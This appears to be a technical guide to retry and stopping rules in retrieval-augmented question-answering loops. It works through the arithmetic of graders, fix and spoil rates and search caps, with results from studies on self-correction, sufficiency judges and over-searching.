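The labels used to tune a refusal policy can also distort it. Feng and colleagues used exact match to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence, but exact match marked 42% of correct answers wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than the model's raw confidence did, and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the overall loss was smaller and could have been due to chance. Still, a developer should set a refusal threshold using labels that count correct answers as correct even when they are worded differently.

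### False premises and ambiguous questions

Some questions rest on a false premise, which the system should correct instead of answering or refusing. For example, a user may ask how to get the promotional extension on a paid plan when the policy limits it to the free trial. The system should reply, "The extension is not available on paid plans. Verified new users can get it on the free trial." A grader that checks for instructions on extending a paid plan would reject this correction.

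A loop should correct a question's premise only when a passage contradicts it. Suppose the user asks when the student discount ends, and no passage mentions one. "There is no student discount" is an unsupported claim, since the discount may be newer than the documents. *DeclineCraft* (2026) separates such denials from honest refusals and recommends wording like "we could not verify that". Every item in its test questions exists, so it counts a denial of an answerable question as a wrong answer. AbstentionBench's prompt, by contrast, counts pointing out a problem in the question as a form of abstention. A loop should distinguish corrections from refusals, since a refusal requires only that the passages be insufficient.

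When a question is ambiguous, the best response may be a clarifying question. If a company offers a 14-day trial for individuals and a 30-day trial for businesses, "How long is the trial?" has two right answers, and giving both is quicker than asking which applies. When there are many possible answers, or the answer depends on the user's circumstances, the system should ask which case applies, end the run and wait for the reply. The grader can test whether the clarifying question was necessary by checking whether the passages give different answers for different readings. If both trials lasted 14 days, the system should give that answer without asking.

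## Calculating whether a retry will help

A retry can turn a wrong answer into a right one, or a right answer into a wrong one. Its net effect on accuracy depends on five rates:

- p, the share of first drafts that are right
- a, the share of right drafts that the grader accepts
- b, the share of wrong drafts that the grader accepts
- f, the chance that a retry fixes a wrong draft that the grader has rejected
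- h, the chance that a retry spoils a right draft that the grader has rejected

The false acceptance rate is therefore b, and the false rejection rate is 1 − a.

### The effect of one retry

The following derivation is original arithmetic, not a published result. A share 1 − p of the first drafts are wrong. The grader rejects a share 1 − b of those, and the retry fixes a share f of the rejected ones, so the loop gains (1 − p)(1 − b)f. By the same reasoning, it loses p(1 − a)h. The change in accuracy is

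Δ = (1 − p)(1 − b)f − p(1 − a)h

Accepted drafts drop out because the loop leaves them alone.

In this example, a grader accepts 90% of correct drafts and 50% of wrong ones, and a retry turns 30% of the correct drafts it receives into wrong ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 questions in two systems.

| | Strong first drafts | Weak first drafts |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-draft accuracy (p) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
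| Chance of a fix (f) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Right drafts rejected | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 50 | 250 |
| Drafts fixed | 10 | 75 |
| Drafts spoiled | 27 | 15 |
| Change in accuracy | −1.7 points | +6.0 points |

Most of the difference comes from p. If f were 0.3, the strong system would still lose 1.2 points. Its grader is five times as likely to reject a wrong draft as a right one, but right drafts are so common that they make up 90 of the 140 rejections.

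Rearranging the formula shows that a retry raises accuracy only if

f / h > [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − a) / (1 − b)]

The first bracket is 1 at p = 0.5, 9 at p = 0.9 and 19 at p = 0.95. With this grader and h = 0.3, f has to exceed 0.06 in the weak system and 0.54 in the strong one.

Even if the grader rejected every wrong draft, the strong system would still lose 0.7 points with the loop, because the retry fixes so few of them. Accepting 97% of right drafts instead of 90% would turn the loss into a gain of 0.2 points. When first drafts are usually right, it makes sense to reduce false rejections first.

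### The same repair rate, opposite results

If there is no grader and every draft gets a retry, a and b are both 0 and the formula becomes (1 − p)f − ph. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) both use this identity. Zhang had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers without new evidence. The tests included GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about a passage in the prompt.

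| Model | Test | Drafts right | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts spoiled | Change (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

Both Llama models fixed 35.0% of their wrong drafts. The larger one turned a much smaller share of its correct drafts wrong, but it still lost accuracy because it started with 2,921 correct drafts and only 349 wrong ones. The 8B model's first-draft accuracy of 17.4% is very low for a model of its kind on GSM8K, so the set-up probably made its first drafts worse and left many easy errors to fix.

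### Retrying until the grader accepts

Some loops, such as the LangGraph tutorial's, retry until an answer passes. Suppose that every attempt is independent and has the same p, a and b. On each attempt, the chance of a right answer that passes is pa, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is (1 − p)b. Otherwise the loop tries again with the same odds. Of the answers that eventually pass, the share that are right is

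pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

With p = 0.7, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, this is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09), or 87.5%.

| Attempts allowed | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Still rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 85.6% | 12.2% | 2.2% |
| No limit | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

In every row, 87.5% of the accepted answers are right, so more attempts leave fewer questions unanswered without making the accepted answers more reliable. To raise the ceiling, the developer has to improve the drafts or the grader. False acceptances matter most here, since halving b raises the ceiling to 93.3%, while raising a to 1 raises it only to 88.6%.

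Changing only the grading prompt can change the ceiling substantially. In *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) gave the same 14B model two grading prompts on 900 human-labelled RAGTruth responses, 66.4% of them grounded. One prompt combined grounding with several other criteria, such as whether the response satisfied the request. The model accepted nearly everything, which puts the ceiling for grounded answers at 66.2%, no better than having no grader. When the prompt asked only whether the evidence supported every claim, the ceiling was 90.7%, but the model rejected a third of the grounded responses.

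Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this limit in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find the accepted programs that were wrong. Weaker models produced more of these false acceptances. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model cannot match the strong model's accuracy by retrying, even with an unlimited budget.

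### Hard questions are left over

If retries were independent, a retry would have the same chance of success as a first draft, so f would equal p and h would equal 1 − p. The change in accuracy would then be p(1 − p)(a − b), which is positive for any grader that accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The strong system above would gain 3.6 points, but it loses 1.7 because its f is 0.2 instead of 0.9.

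One reason for a low f is that questions differ in difficulty, so a rejection is evidence that the question is hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves 87% of easy tasks and 13% of hard ones on each attempt, and 42% of the tasks are hard. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those values imply the following:

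| Attempt | Remaining tasks that are hard | Newly accepted programs that are right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

By the third attempt, a newly accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. With no limit on attempts, 71.6% of accepted programs would be right, but the simple ceiling formula predicts 83.5% from the average p. The formula therefore overestimates this share whenever a system gets a mix of easy and hard questions.

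The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If an unanswered task scores 0, a right program scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, this model should stop after two attempts. If the penalty for a wrong program is 2, it should stop after one, and if the penalty is above about 5, it should not try at all. In an experiment with 200 programs per task, Stroebl and colleagues found that with a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. With smaller penalties, the best limit varied more because false acceptances rose steeply for some models and slowly for others.

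A retrieval loop can also have a low f because a new answer from the same passages cannot supply a fact they lack, and a model that misreads a passage once is likely to misread it again. If the retry repeats the draft, as in the LangGraph tutorial, f and h are both close to 0.

### A second look at the same evidence

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, without outside help. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, perhaps because the review prompt made it more likely to switch options.

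The result reversed when Huang and colleagues used the true answers to decide which drafts to revise. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K then rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Using the true answers is equivalent to having a perfect grader, with a = 1 and b = 0, so Reitich could work out that the model fixed exactly four of its nine wrong answers. Without the true answers, the first round had a net loss of eight correct answers. The published totals are consistent with spoiling eight and fixing none, or with spoiling 17 and fixing all nine.

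Huang and colleagues also tested other uses for the extra calls. A majority vote among nine separate GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2% on GSM8K. A debate among copies of the model, which also used nine responses, scored 83.0%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no convincing success on general tasks when the feedback came from a prompted model. Several reported successes had used the true answers during the loop or started from badly prompted first drafts. The exceptions were tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Checking an answer claim by claim against passages has some of the same advantage. The survey concluded that models can usually revise well when they get reliable feedback, and that producing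 this feedback is the bottleneck.

Revision can still lower accuracy in newer models. In Zhang's tests, revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ and 10 of 28 on GSM8K. BoolQ is closer to RAG because the model has the passage for both the draft and the revision. Zhang also tried five revision instructions on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while stronger encouragement to switch answers made more correct drafts wrong than wrong drafts correct.

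Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, came close to measuring f directly. They gave five models 709 four-option questions about mathematical reasoning, then told each model which of its answers were wrong without giving the right ones. Guessing among the three remaining options would succeed a third of the time. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large fixed only 17% of their errors, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. The models' first-draft accuracy was between 75% and 95%, so f was far below p for every model, even with a perfect grader.

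When the models had to judge their own answers, their accuracy rose or fell by less than 1.5 points. They revised wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors, but the revisions did not reliably improve accuracy. Human annotators under the same conditions improved from 83.0% to 88.0%.

A model's strength does not reliably predict its f. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 reached a correction rate of 68% after three rounds, while DeepSeek stopped improving at 20% after one. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, however, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest correction rate. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so a developer has to measure f on the actual system.

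Later rounds tend to be worse than the first. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy levelled off after one or two rounds. Free-text answers developed new errors as revisions accumulated, while multiple-choice answers seldom changed. RAG systems usually write free text, so h may rise with each round.

Some evidence also favours self-review. In *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, Candussio (2026) had models answer multi-hop questions, comment on their answers and then make a final choice, with the relevant passages available at every stage. This beat both the models' standard answers and chain-of-thought prompting. But the questions were multiple-choice and the passages were ideal, which removes two common sources of failure in a real loop. A vote among the same number of answers would also have been a harder baseline.

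### What new information changes

A new search can raise f by supplying the missing fact. In Shao and colleagues' HotpotQA test, the second search found the answer, on balance, for about a third of the questions the first had missed. The model must still use the new text correctly, so f would probably be lower than a third.

Kamoi and colleagues report wide agreement that reliable outside information improves corrections, but they warn about unfair comparisons. Some methods search only at the correction stage, after the model has drafted an answer from memory. Much of their gain might come from the search alone, which an ordinary RAG system does before its first draft. A fair test of a retry would compare the loop with single-pass RAG that has access to the same sources.

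New information can also raise h. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solution to each of 500 arithmetic problems. With solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 wrong answers and spoiled 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With solutions from Llama 3.2, Mistral fixed 263 and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a programming test, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own working programs. It broke 28 when it had only the task and its program, and 100 when it also had material from Mistral.

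Irrelevant or outdated passages from a second search could do similar damage in a retrieval loop. The loop should keep the first draft and its passages in case the new evidence is no better. Rewriting an answer and searching again can have very different values of f and h, so it also makes sense to measure them separately for each kind of retry.

### Graders that share the generator's mistakes

A model that grades its own answers may be too lenient, as happened in the FACTS Grounding tests. Tao and colleagues found that models revised their own answers less often than other models' answers, a much larger gap than in people. Leniency raises both a and b. It protects right drafts but leaves more errors in place, and it can lower the maximum accuracy that repeated retries reach.

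Using a different model as the grader avoids this favouritism, but two models can still make the same mistake. Suppose the grader shares a fifth of the generator's errors and accepts all of those, along with 30% of the other wrong answers. Then b is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the ceiling in the earlier example falls from 87.5% to 82.7%. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges are much less reliable on questions they cannot answer themselves, which suggests that such overlap is a real danger.

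A second model is most useful if it is stronger. When Tao and colleagues had models revise each other's answers to the mathematics questions, only DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate, improved a broad range of them. On a task of predicting film ratings from reviews, the models mostly made each other's answers worse. The models were revising, not grading, so this is only indirect evidence about b. Developers can measure b directly, preferably on the generator's own wrong answers, because artificial errors or errors from another model may be much easier for the grader to catch.

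### Estimating the five rates

All five rates can come from one labelled sample:

1. Draw a random sample of real questions and run the loop, saving each draft, verdict and retry.
2. Have people mark every first draft right or wrong without seeing the grader's verdict. The share marked right is p.
3. Divide the number of accepted right drafts by the number of right drafts to get a, and do the same with the wrong drafts to get b.
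4. Mark the retries too. Among the rejected drafts, the share of wrong ones that became right is f, and the share of right ones that became wrong is h.

A sample that seems large may contain few errors. With 200 questions and p = 0.9, only 20 drafts are wrong. If the grader accepts ten of them, the estimate of b is 0.5, with a 95% margin of

±1.96 · √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ ±0.22

The true b could easily be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.72. The estimate of f is even less precise because it comes from only the ten wrong drafts that the grader rejected. If the retry fixes two of them, the 95% range for f is roughly 6% to 51%.

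If the developer only wants to know whether the retry helps, a better method is to subtract the number of spoiled drafts from the number of fixed ones and divide by the number of questions. With two fixed and five spoiled out of 200, the change is −1.5 points, with a margin of about 2.6 points either way, so the sample is too small to show whether the retry helps or hurts. For an 80% chance of detecting the strong system's true loss of 1.7 points, the developer would need about 1,000 questions, but 200 are enough for the weak system's gain of 6 points.

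For 1,000 questions, people need to label only the rejected drafts and their retries, because an accepted draft cannot change. The strong system's grader would reject about 140 drafts. People can also skip any pair in which the draft and retry give the same answer.

The separate rates are still worth estimating because they show whether to work on the grader or the retry. They can also help predict what happens when p changes, but only if the questions stay similar. Reitich tested such predictions on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. A single set of rates predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points on average for the original mix. When all the problems came from one level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. A RAG developer should therefore separate single-fact questions from multi-hop ones if there are enough of each. For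 small groups, Reitich adds half a case to the count and one to the total, so no fixes in ten tries gives an f of 0.5/11, or about 5%, instead of 0.

A developer should also compare the loop with a version that retries every question, because a poor grader can block useful retries. Zhang trained a gate, a small classifier that decides from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised and 86.0% with the gate. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions kept out of its training. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the grader's prompt and threshold on one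 set of questions and measuring the effect of the retry on another.

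## Deciding when to stop searching

A retry can raise average accuracy without helping most of the questions that get one. A stopping rule determines, for each question, whether the loop searches again. Stopping too early leaves the system without the evidence it needs, while unnecessary searches add cost and may bring in passages that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

| Rule | What it needs | Typical error |
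|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | a count of searches | cuts off hard questions and lets easy ones run on |
| No new passages | passage identifiers from every search | mistakes a stuck query for a finished search |
| Model confidence | recent answers, token probabilities | stops on a wrong answer that the model repeats |
| Judge of overall sufficiency | question, passages, usually a draft answer | accepts partial evidence |
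| Learned value of continuing | question, passages, many full-length training runs | searches too long, because the training ignores cost |
| Coverage of each required fact | passages, a list of the facts | never stops if the list is wrong |

### What a fixed cap achieves

A cap needs only a counter, which the LangGraph tutorial lacked. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, tested different caps on 200 HotpotQA questions with Search-R1, the agent trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to search. Exact match was 18.5% with no search and 34.0%, 43.0%, 46.0% and 47.0% with one, two, three and four searches. Each additional search helped less, and the fourth added one point. When the agent itself chose where to stop, it averaged 2.6 searches and scored 46.5%, about the same as with a cap of three.

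Before each search, Luo also had the model answer from the passages collected so far. In 27.3% of cases, its answer was already correct, so the search was unnecessary. A rule with perfect hindsight could have removed a quarter of the searches without losing any right answers. Choosing the best moment to answer each question would have raised exact match to 51.5%. This is the most any stopping rule could have achieved with this agent, because stopping at a different time cannot supply a passage that no search found.

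### When searches stop finding new passages

The share of passages that the loop has already seen, which can reveal a repeated query, can also serve as a stopping signal. Subtracting it from 1 gives the novelty of a search:

novelty = |D_t \ D_1:t−1| / |D_t|

Here D_t is the set of passages from search t, and D_1:t−1 is the set from all earlier searches. If four of five passages are repeats, novelty is 0.2. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, tracked seven research agents and found that they increasingly returned to the same documents as they searched. In one run, the agent could have answered at step 8 but continued to step 23. Two of the seven, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR, kept gaining accuracy gradually, so a novelty threshold that suits one agent may stop another too early.

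Novelty can fall before the system has found the answer. An agent that keeps searching for William Cooper Nell's marriage will get the same passages about Nell each time and miss the ones about Frederick Douglass. It needs a different query. Soudani and colleagues' controller can therefore direct the agent to continue, change course or stop. Besides novelty, it uses the share of the question's criteria that the evidence meets, the difference between successive queries, and their similarity to the original question. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, the controller reduced the number of searches by an average of 14 and raised accuracy by 3%. Those questions come with explicit criteria, unlike most users' questions, and the result comes from using all four signals together.

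### Confidence in a repeated answer

Asking a model how confident it is is simple but does not work well. In *TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026), models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and 96.5% of the ratings were 5. *TASR* bases its stopping rule on token probabilities instead. The model answers again after each new passage, and the loop stops if the answer matches the previous one and its estimated probability of being right is above 0.25. The estimate comes from the gap in log-probability between the two most likely tokens at the start of the answer. The team used 100 labelled questions per set-up to convert this gap into a probability, separately for each round.

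One example question asks for the title of a 1979 Shakespeare film in which the poet who wrote *Whale Nation* played a main character. After one passage, the model answered "Titus Andronicus", with an estimate of 0.30. A rule based on confidence alone would have stopped the search there. After the second passage, the model gave the right answer, "The Tempest". It repeated that answer after the third, and the loop stopped.

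Across three models and two test sets, the rule averaged an F1 of 57.4 with 3.1 model calls, compared with 54.0 for a fixed three calls and 60.5 for a fixed five. Most of the gain over three calls came from one model, Gemma, and on one test Gemma averaged 4.1 calls, so part of its gain came from reading more. With passages from keyword searches of much larger collections, the rule and a fixed three calls were nearly equal (55.0 against 54.3). The query was never rewritten, and each round only added the next passage from one ranked list, so the results apply more directly to how many passages to read than to whether to search again.

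The rule's main weakness is that a wrong answer can also be stable. In about 3% of runs, the model repeated a wrong answer before retrieving the passage it needed, and the 0.25 threshold corrected only about half of those runs.

### Judging the evidence as a whole

A sufficiency grader like the one Joren and colleagues tested can also decide when to stop searching. In *Knowing You Don't Know*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, which they call a critic, to make this decision. During training, their system, SIM-RAG, attempts questions with known answers. After every search it writes an answer and a rationale, and the training procedure labels the attempt "accept" if the answer is right. The critic learns to predict that label from the question, the passages, the answer and the rationale.

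Yang and colleagues describe this as judging sufficiency, but the labels record whether the answer was correct. A lucky answer from memory is labeled "accept" even if the evidence is insufficient. When the model misreads complete evidence and answers wrongly, the label is "reject", which trains the critic to request an unnecessary search.

On 500 HotpotQA questions, SIM-RAG reached about 30% exact match with up to six rounds, compared with 20% without retrieval. Checking its answers against the true ones, instead of relying on the critic, would have raised the score to 47.2%, so the critic's mistakes lowered it by about 17 points. GPT-4 did even worse as a critic of its own answers to multi-hop questions, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it accepted too many wrong answers.

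The critic learns from one system's behavior, and its developers warn that it may need retraining when the model or retriever changes. Luo confirmed this in a small test of 200 questions, where using the published critic to control Search-R1 turned eight right answers wrong and fixed none.

Luo then trained judges for Search-R1 itself. A plain yes-or-no judge became better at ranking good stopping points above bad ones, yet exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5% as the average number of searches dropped from 2.6 to 1.4. The ranking score covers every point in a run, but the loop ends at the first "stop". Suppose a question needs four searches, and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly stopping after each of the first three. If the errors are independent, the loop stops too early 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time.

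Requiring the judge to list the missing facts as well, in the format of S2G-RAG, reduced premature stops from 18 to 4 and brought exact match back to 35.5%. Luo trained a larger version on 900 questions and tested it on 800 others. The larger version cut searches from 2,081 to 2,004, or 3.7%, and exact match fell by 0.625 points. Of its 69 early stops, 27 came before the system could answer correctly. Only six right answers became wrong, because many of those questions would have ended wrong anyway, and one wrong answer became right.

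The saving is small for a judge that has to run before nearly every search. Luo chose the judge's threshold because 10 of 11 stops were right on the validation questions, but only 62% were right on the new questions in the test.

### Predicting the value of another search

A sufficiency judge rates the evidence retrieved so far. In *Stop-RAG*, Park, Cho and Lee (2025) instead trained a model to predict whether continuing would help. They ran every training question for the full ten rounds and had the system write eight answers at each possible stopping point. The value of stopping there is the average F1 of those answers. The value of continuing is essentially the best average reached in any later round, although the training also mixes in the model's own predictions. If stopping now scores 0.60 and the next three rounds score 0.55, 0.80 and 0.70, the value of continuing is 0.80, even though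 the next round is worse.

The model learns to predict both values from the question and the passages so far. The loop stops if

Q(stop) − Q(continue) > m

where the developer sets the margin m on validation questions. The results below are from Park and colleagues' own pipeline, with 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) as the second multi-hop test set.

| Rule | MuSiQue exact match | Rounds | 2Wiki exact match | Rounds |
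|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always ten rounds | 34.5% | 10.0 | 64.9% | 10.0 |
| Prompted model decides | 34.2% | 7.6 | 64.9% | 5.0 |
| Stop-RAG | 36.8% | 8.6 | 68.2% | 5.1 |

On 2Wiki, Stop-RAG scored 3.3 points higher than the prompted model with almost the same number of rounds, so it was evidently better at choosing which questions to continue. But with CoRAG, a system whose generator was trained on a fixed number of rounds, Stop-RAG did slightly worse on HotpotQA than always using ten rounds (54.7% against 55.0%).

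The training target probably overestimates the value of continuing. It scores continuing by the best later round, as if the loop could always recognize that round and stop there. It also includes no penalty for searching, which may be why Stop-RAG still used 8.6 of ten rounds on MuSiQue. A developer can lower m to stop sooner. For example, if a search is worthwhile only when it raises F1 by at least 0.02, m = −0.02 is a reasonable starting point.

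### HALT: checking each required fact

*HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) checks the evidence for each fact that an answer needs. For the *North Star* question, these facts would be that Frederick Douglass published the newspaper and that Helen Pitts married him. After every search, a 3B verifier compares each fact with each new sentence and labels the pair a match, a partial match or no match. HALT keeps the best label for each fact and stops searching once every fact has a match. Because the verifier reads one sentence at a time, it may miss a fact that is spread over two sentences.

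The main experiments tested an agent that breaks each question into follow-up questions, on up to 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop test sets. The agent searched only the few paragraphs supplied with each question, which always included the ones needed to answer it. With a 3B model, it used its whole search budget on 78–88% of questions. The paper gives the limit as eight searches, but full runs averaged 5.5 to 5.7, so the logged runs probably had a smaller budget.

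Roh and Han first took the claims from the annotations in the test data. With these "gold" claims, the number of searches fell by 20–45%, and exact match changed by 1.5 points or less. A live system has no annotations, so they also had a 3B model write the claims from the question alone. With those claims, the number of searches fell by 2–18%. The table gives exact match, with the average number of searches in brackets.

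| Rule | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full run | 18.2% (5.5) | 30.6% (5.7) | 7.6% (5.5) |
| Cap of three | 18.4% (3.0) | 29.4% (3.0) | 6.6% (3.0) |
| Cap of five | 18.7% (5.0) | 30.9% (5.0) | 7.6% (5.0) |
| HALT, generated claims | 18.5% (4.6) | 30.5% (4.7) | 7.5% (5.4) |
| HALT, gold claims | 19.9% (3.5) | 29.7% (3.2) | 8.6% (4.5) |

The MuSiQue result for gold claims leaves out 115 questions that had no usable claims. The agent got all 115 wrong, so the 8.6% is too high to compare with the rest of the column.

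A cap of five was at least as accurate as HALT with generated claims on all three sets, and the average number of searches was about the same. Even with gold claims, HALT was only 0.3 points better than a cap of three on HotpotQA. For this agent, a well-chosen cap would have provided most of the benefit without a verifier.

Generated claims save less partly because the model writes them before the first search, when it may not know who published *The North Star*. If it guesses Nell, no passage will match the claim, and the agent will search until it reaches its limit. On questions where none of the generated names matched an annotated one, HALT never stopped the search. The verifier can also accept claims it should reject. When Roh and Han swapped in gold claims from a different question, HALT still stopped on 3.4% of 2Wiki questions and 19.6% of HotpotQA questions, although almost none of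 those claims should have matched.

A 7B version of the agent had the opposite problem. It nearly always stopped by itself, and on 51–79% of questions it did so before HALT had matched every claim. Roh and Han forced it to continue on those questions until every claim had a match or the budget ran out. On 511 HotpotQA questions, exact match rose from 0.162 to 0.323. Searching until the budget ran out on all 511 gave 0.311, so nearly all of the gain came from searching more. The coverage check mainly helped by identifying which questions needed more searching. Exact match rose by 26.2 points on questions where the extra searches led to a match for every claim, and by 2.7 points on the others.

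The gain over the whole HotpotQA sample was 8.2 points with gold claims and 7.1 with generated ones. On the other two sets, it was between 2.7 and 4.3 points. Coverage therefore seems more useful for preventing early stops than for saving searches.

When the 3B agent searched all of Wikipedia, HALT stopped it on only 6.4% of HotpotQA questions, even with gold claims, and on 3 of 125 Bamboogle questions with generated claims. The agent's exact match on HotpotQA had dropped from 0.306 to 0.109, so it often lacked evidence that matched the claims. Where HALT did stop, exact match was 0.391. Full coverage was a good sign that an answer could be trusted, but stopping on it saved only 4% of the searches.

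The verifier processed about 5,000 to 8,500 more tokens per question than HALT saved in generated text. The system was still faster because the verifier can score many short pairs at once. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the average time fell from 47.4 to 40.6 seconds with generated claims.

Roh and Han also compared HALT with their own versions of Stop-RAG and SIM-RAG, both of which were yes-or-no classifiers. At the default threshold, these versions stopped searching on at most 1.4% of questions. Roh and Han's comparison is weak evidence about the original methods, because a yes-or-no version of Stop-RAG scored 33.3% in Park and colleagues' tests on MuSiQue, against 36.8% for the full method.

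### Searching for answers that do not exist

Most of these tests contain only answerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2026 Apple study by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, used nearly 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones include questions about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), questions with a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and ambiguous questions ("What is the capital of Georgia?").

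Access to search raised nine models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered their rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. These are changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points, which the paper reports in relative terms as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss.

To compare the benefit with the cost, Xie and colleagues define tokens per correctness (TPC):

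TPC = Σ Cost(q) / Σ Correct(q)

Cost(q) = g + 0.25x + 500s

For each question q, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. Correct(q) is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention, and 0 otherwise. If a system writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice per question, its total per question is 200 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,700. If 68% of its responses are correct, TPC is 1,700 / 0.68 = 2,500. Suppose a third search adds 1,200 tokens of reading and raises the share of correct responses to 70%. The total per question rises to 2,500, and TPC rises to 2,500 / 0.70 = 3,571.

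That average obscures how many tokens the improvement took. Over 100 questions, the third search uses 80,000 tokens and produces two more correct responses, or 40,000 tokens for each additional one. A developer deciding on a cap needs this marginal figure. Choosing by TPC alone would usually mean not searching at all, since the nine models averaged 382 without search and 765 with it.

The weight of 500 per search also appears to be miscalculated. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs about as much as 8,300 output tokens. Their TPC figures therefore understate the cost of a paid search service.

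They also varied how many searches o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, could make. In this table, accuracy is the average of answer accuracy and abstention accuracy.

| Searches allowed | Accuracy | TPC |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Answer accuracy levelled off at about seven searches. Abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with nineteen, so combined accuracy was highest at three searches. A system whose users seldom ask unanswerable questions could reasonably allow more than three. The TPC figures here are several times higher than those in the study's main results for the same model, so only their trend is informative.

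Searching may harm abstention because documents seldom indicate that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models abstained at least 89% of the time when all the retrieved documents did so, but at most 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. Telling six models in the prompt that abstention was a valid response raised abstention accuracy from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered TPC from 733 to 555, while answer accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

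### A practical rule and its log signs

A sensible starting point is a cap based on the system's own questions. The developer runs a labelled sample to a generous limit, saves a draft answer after every search, and sets the cap where further correct answers cost more than they are worth. The sample should include questions that the collection cannot answer. Within the cap, a checklist of required facts can decide each case:

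```
after each search:
    update the list of required facts with any names just found
    if the passages support every fact:
        answer
    else if the cap is reached:
        abstain on the missing facts
    else if most passages are repeats or the same fact is still missing:
        try a different kind of query or another source
        if none is left, abstain on the missing facts
    else:
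        search for a missing fact
```

Updating the list avoids HALT's need to guess the publisher before the first search. The answer still has to pass the grounding and answer checks. If the checklist does no better than a plain cap with the same average number of searches, the cap is the better choice.

The logs can show which way the rule errs:

| Stopping too early | Stopping too late |
|---|---|
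| The loop answers while a required fact has no supporting passage | The draft answer stays the same over several searches |
| Multi-hop questions often get only one search | Most returned passages are repeats |
| Extra searches turn wrong answers right | An earlier draft was right and the final answer is wrong |

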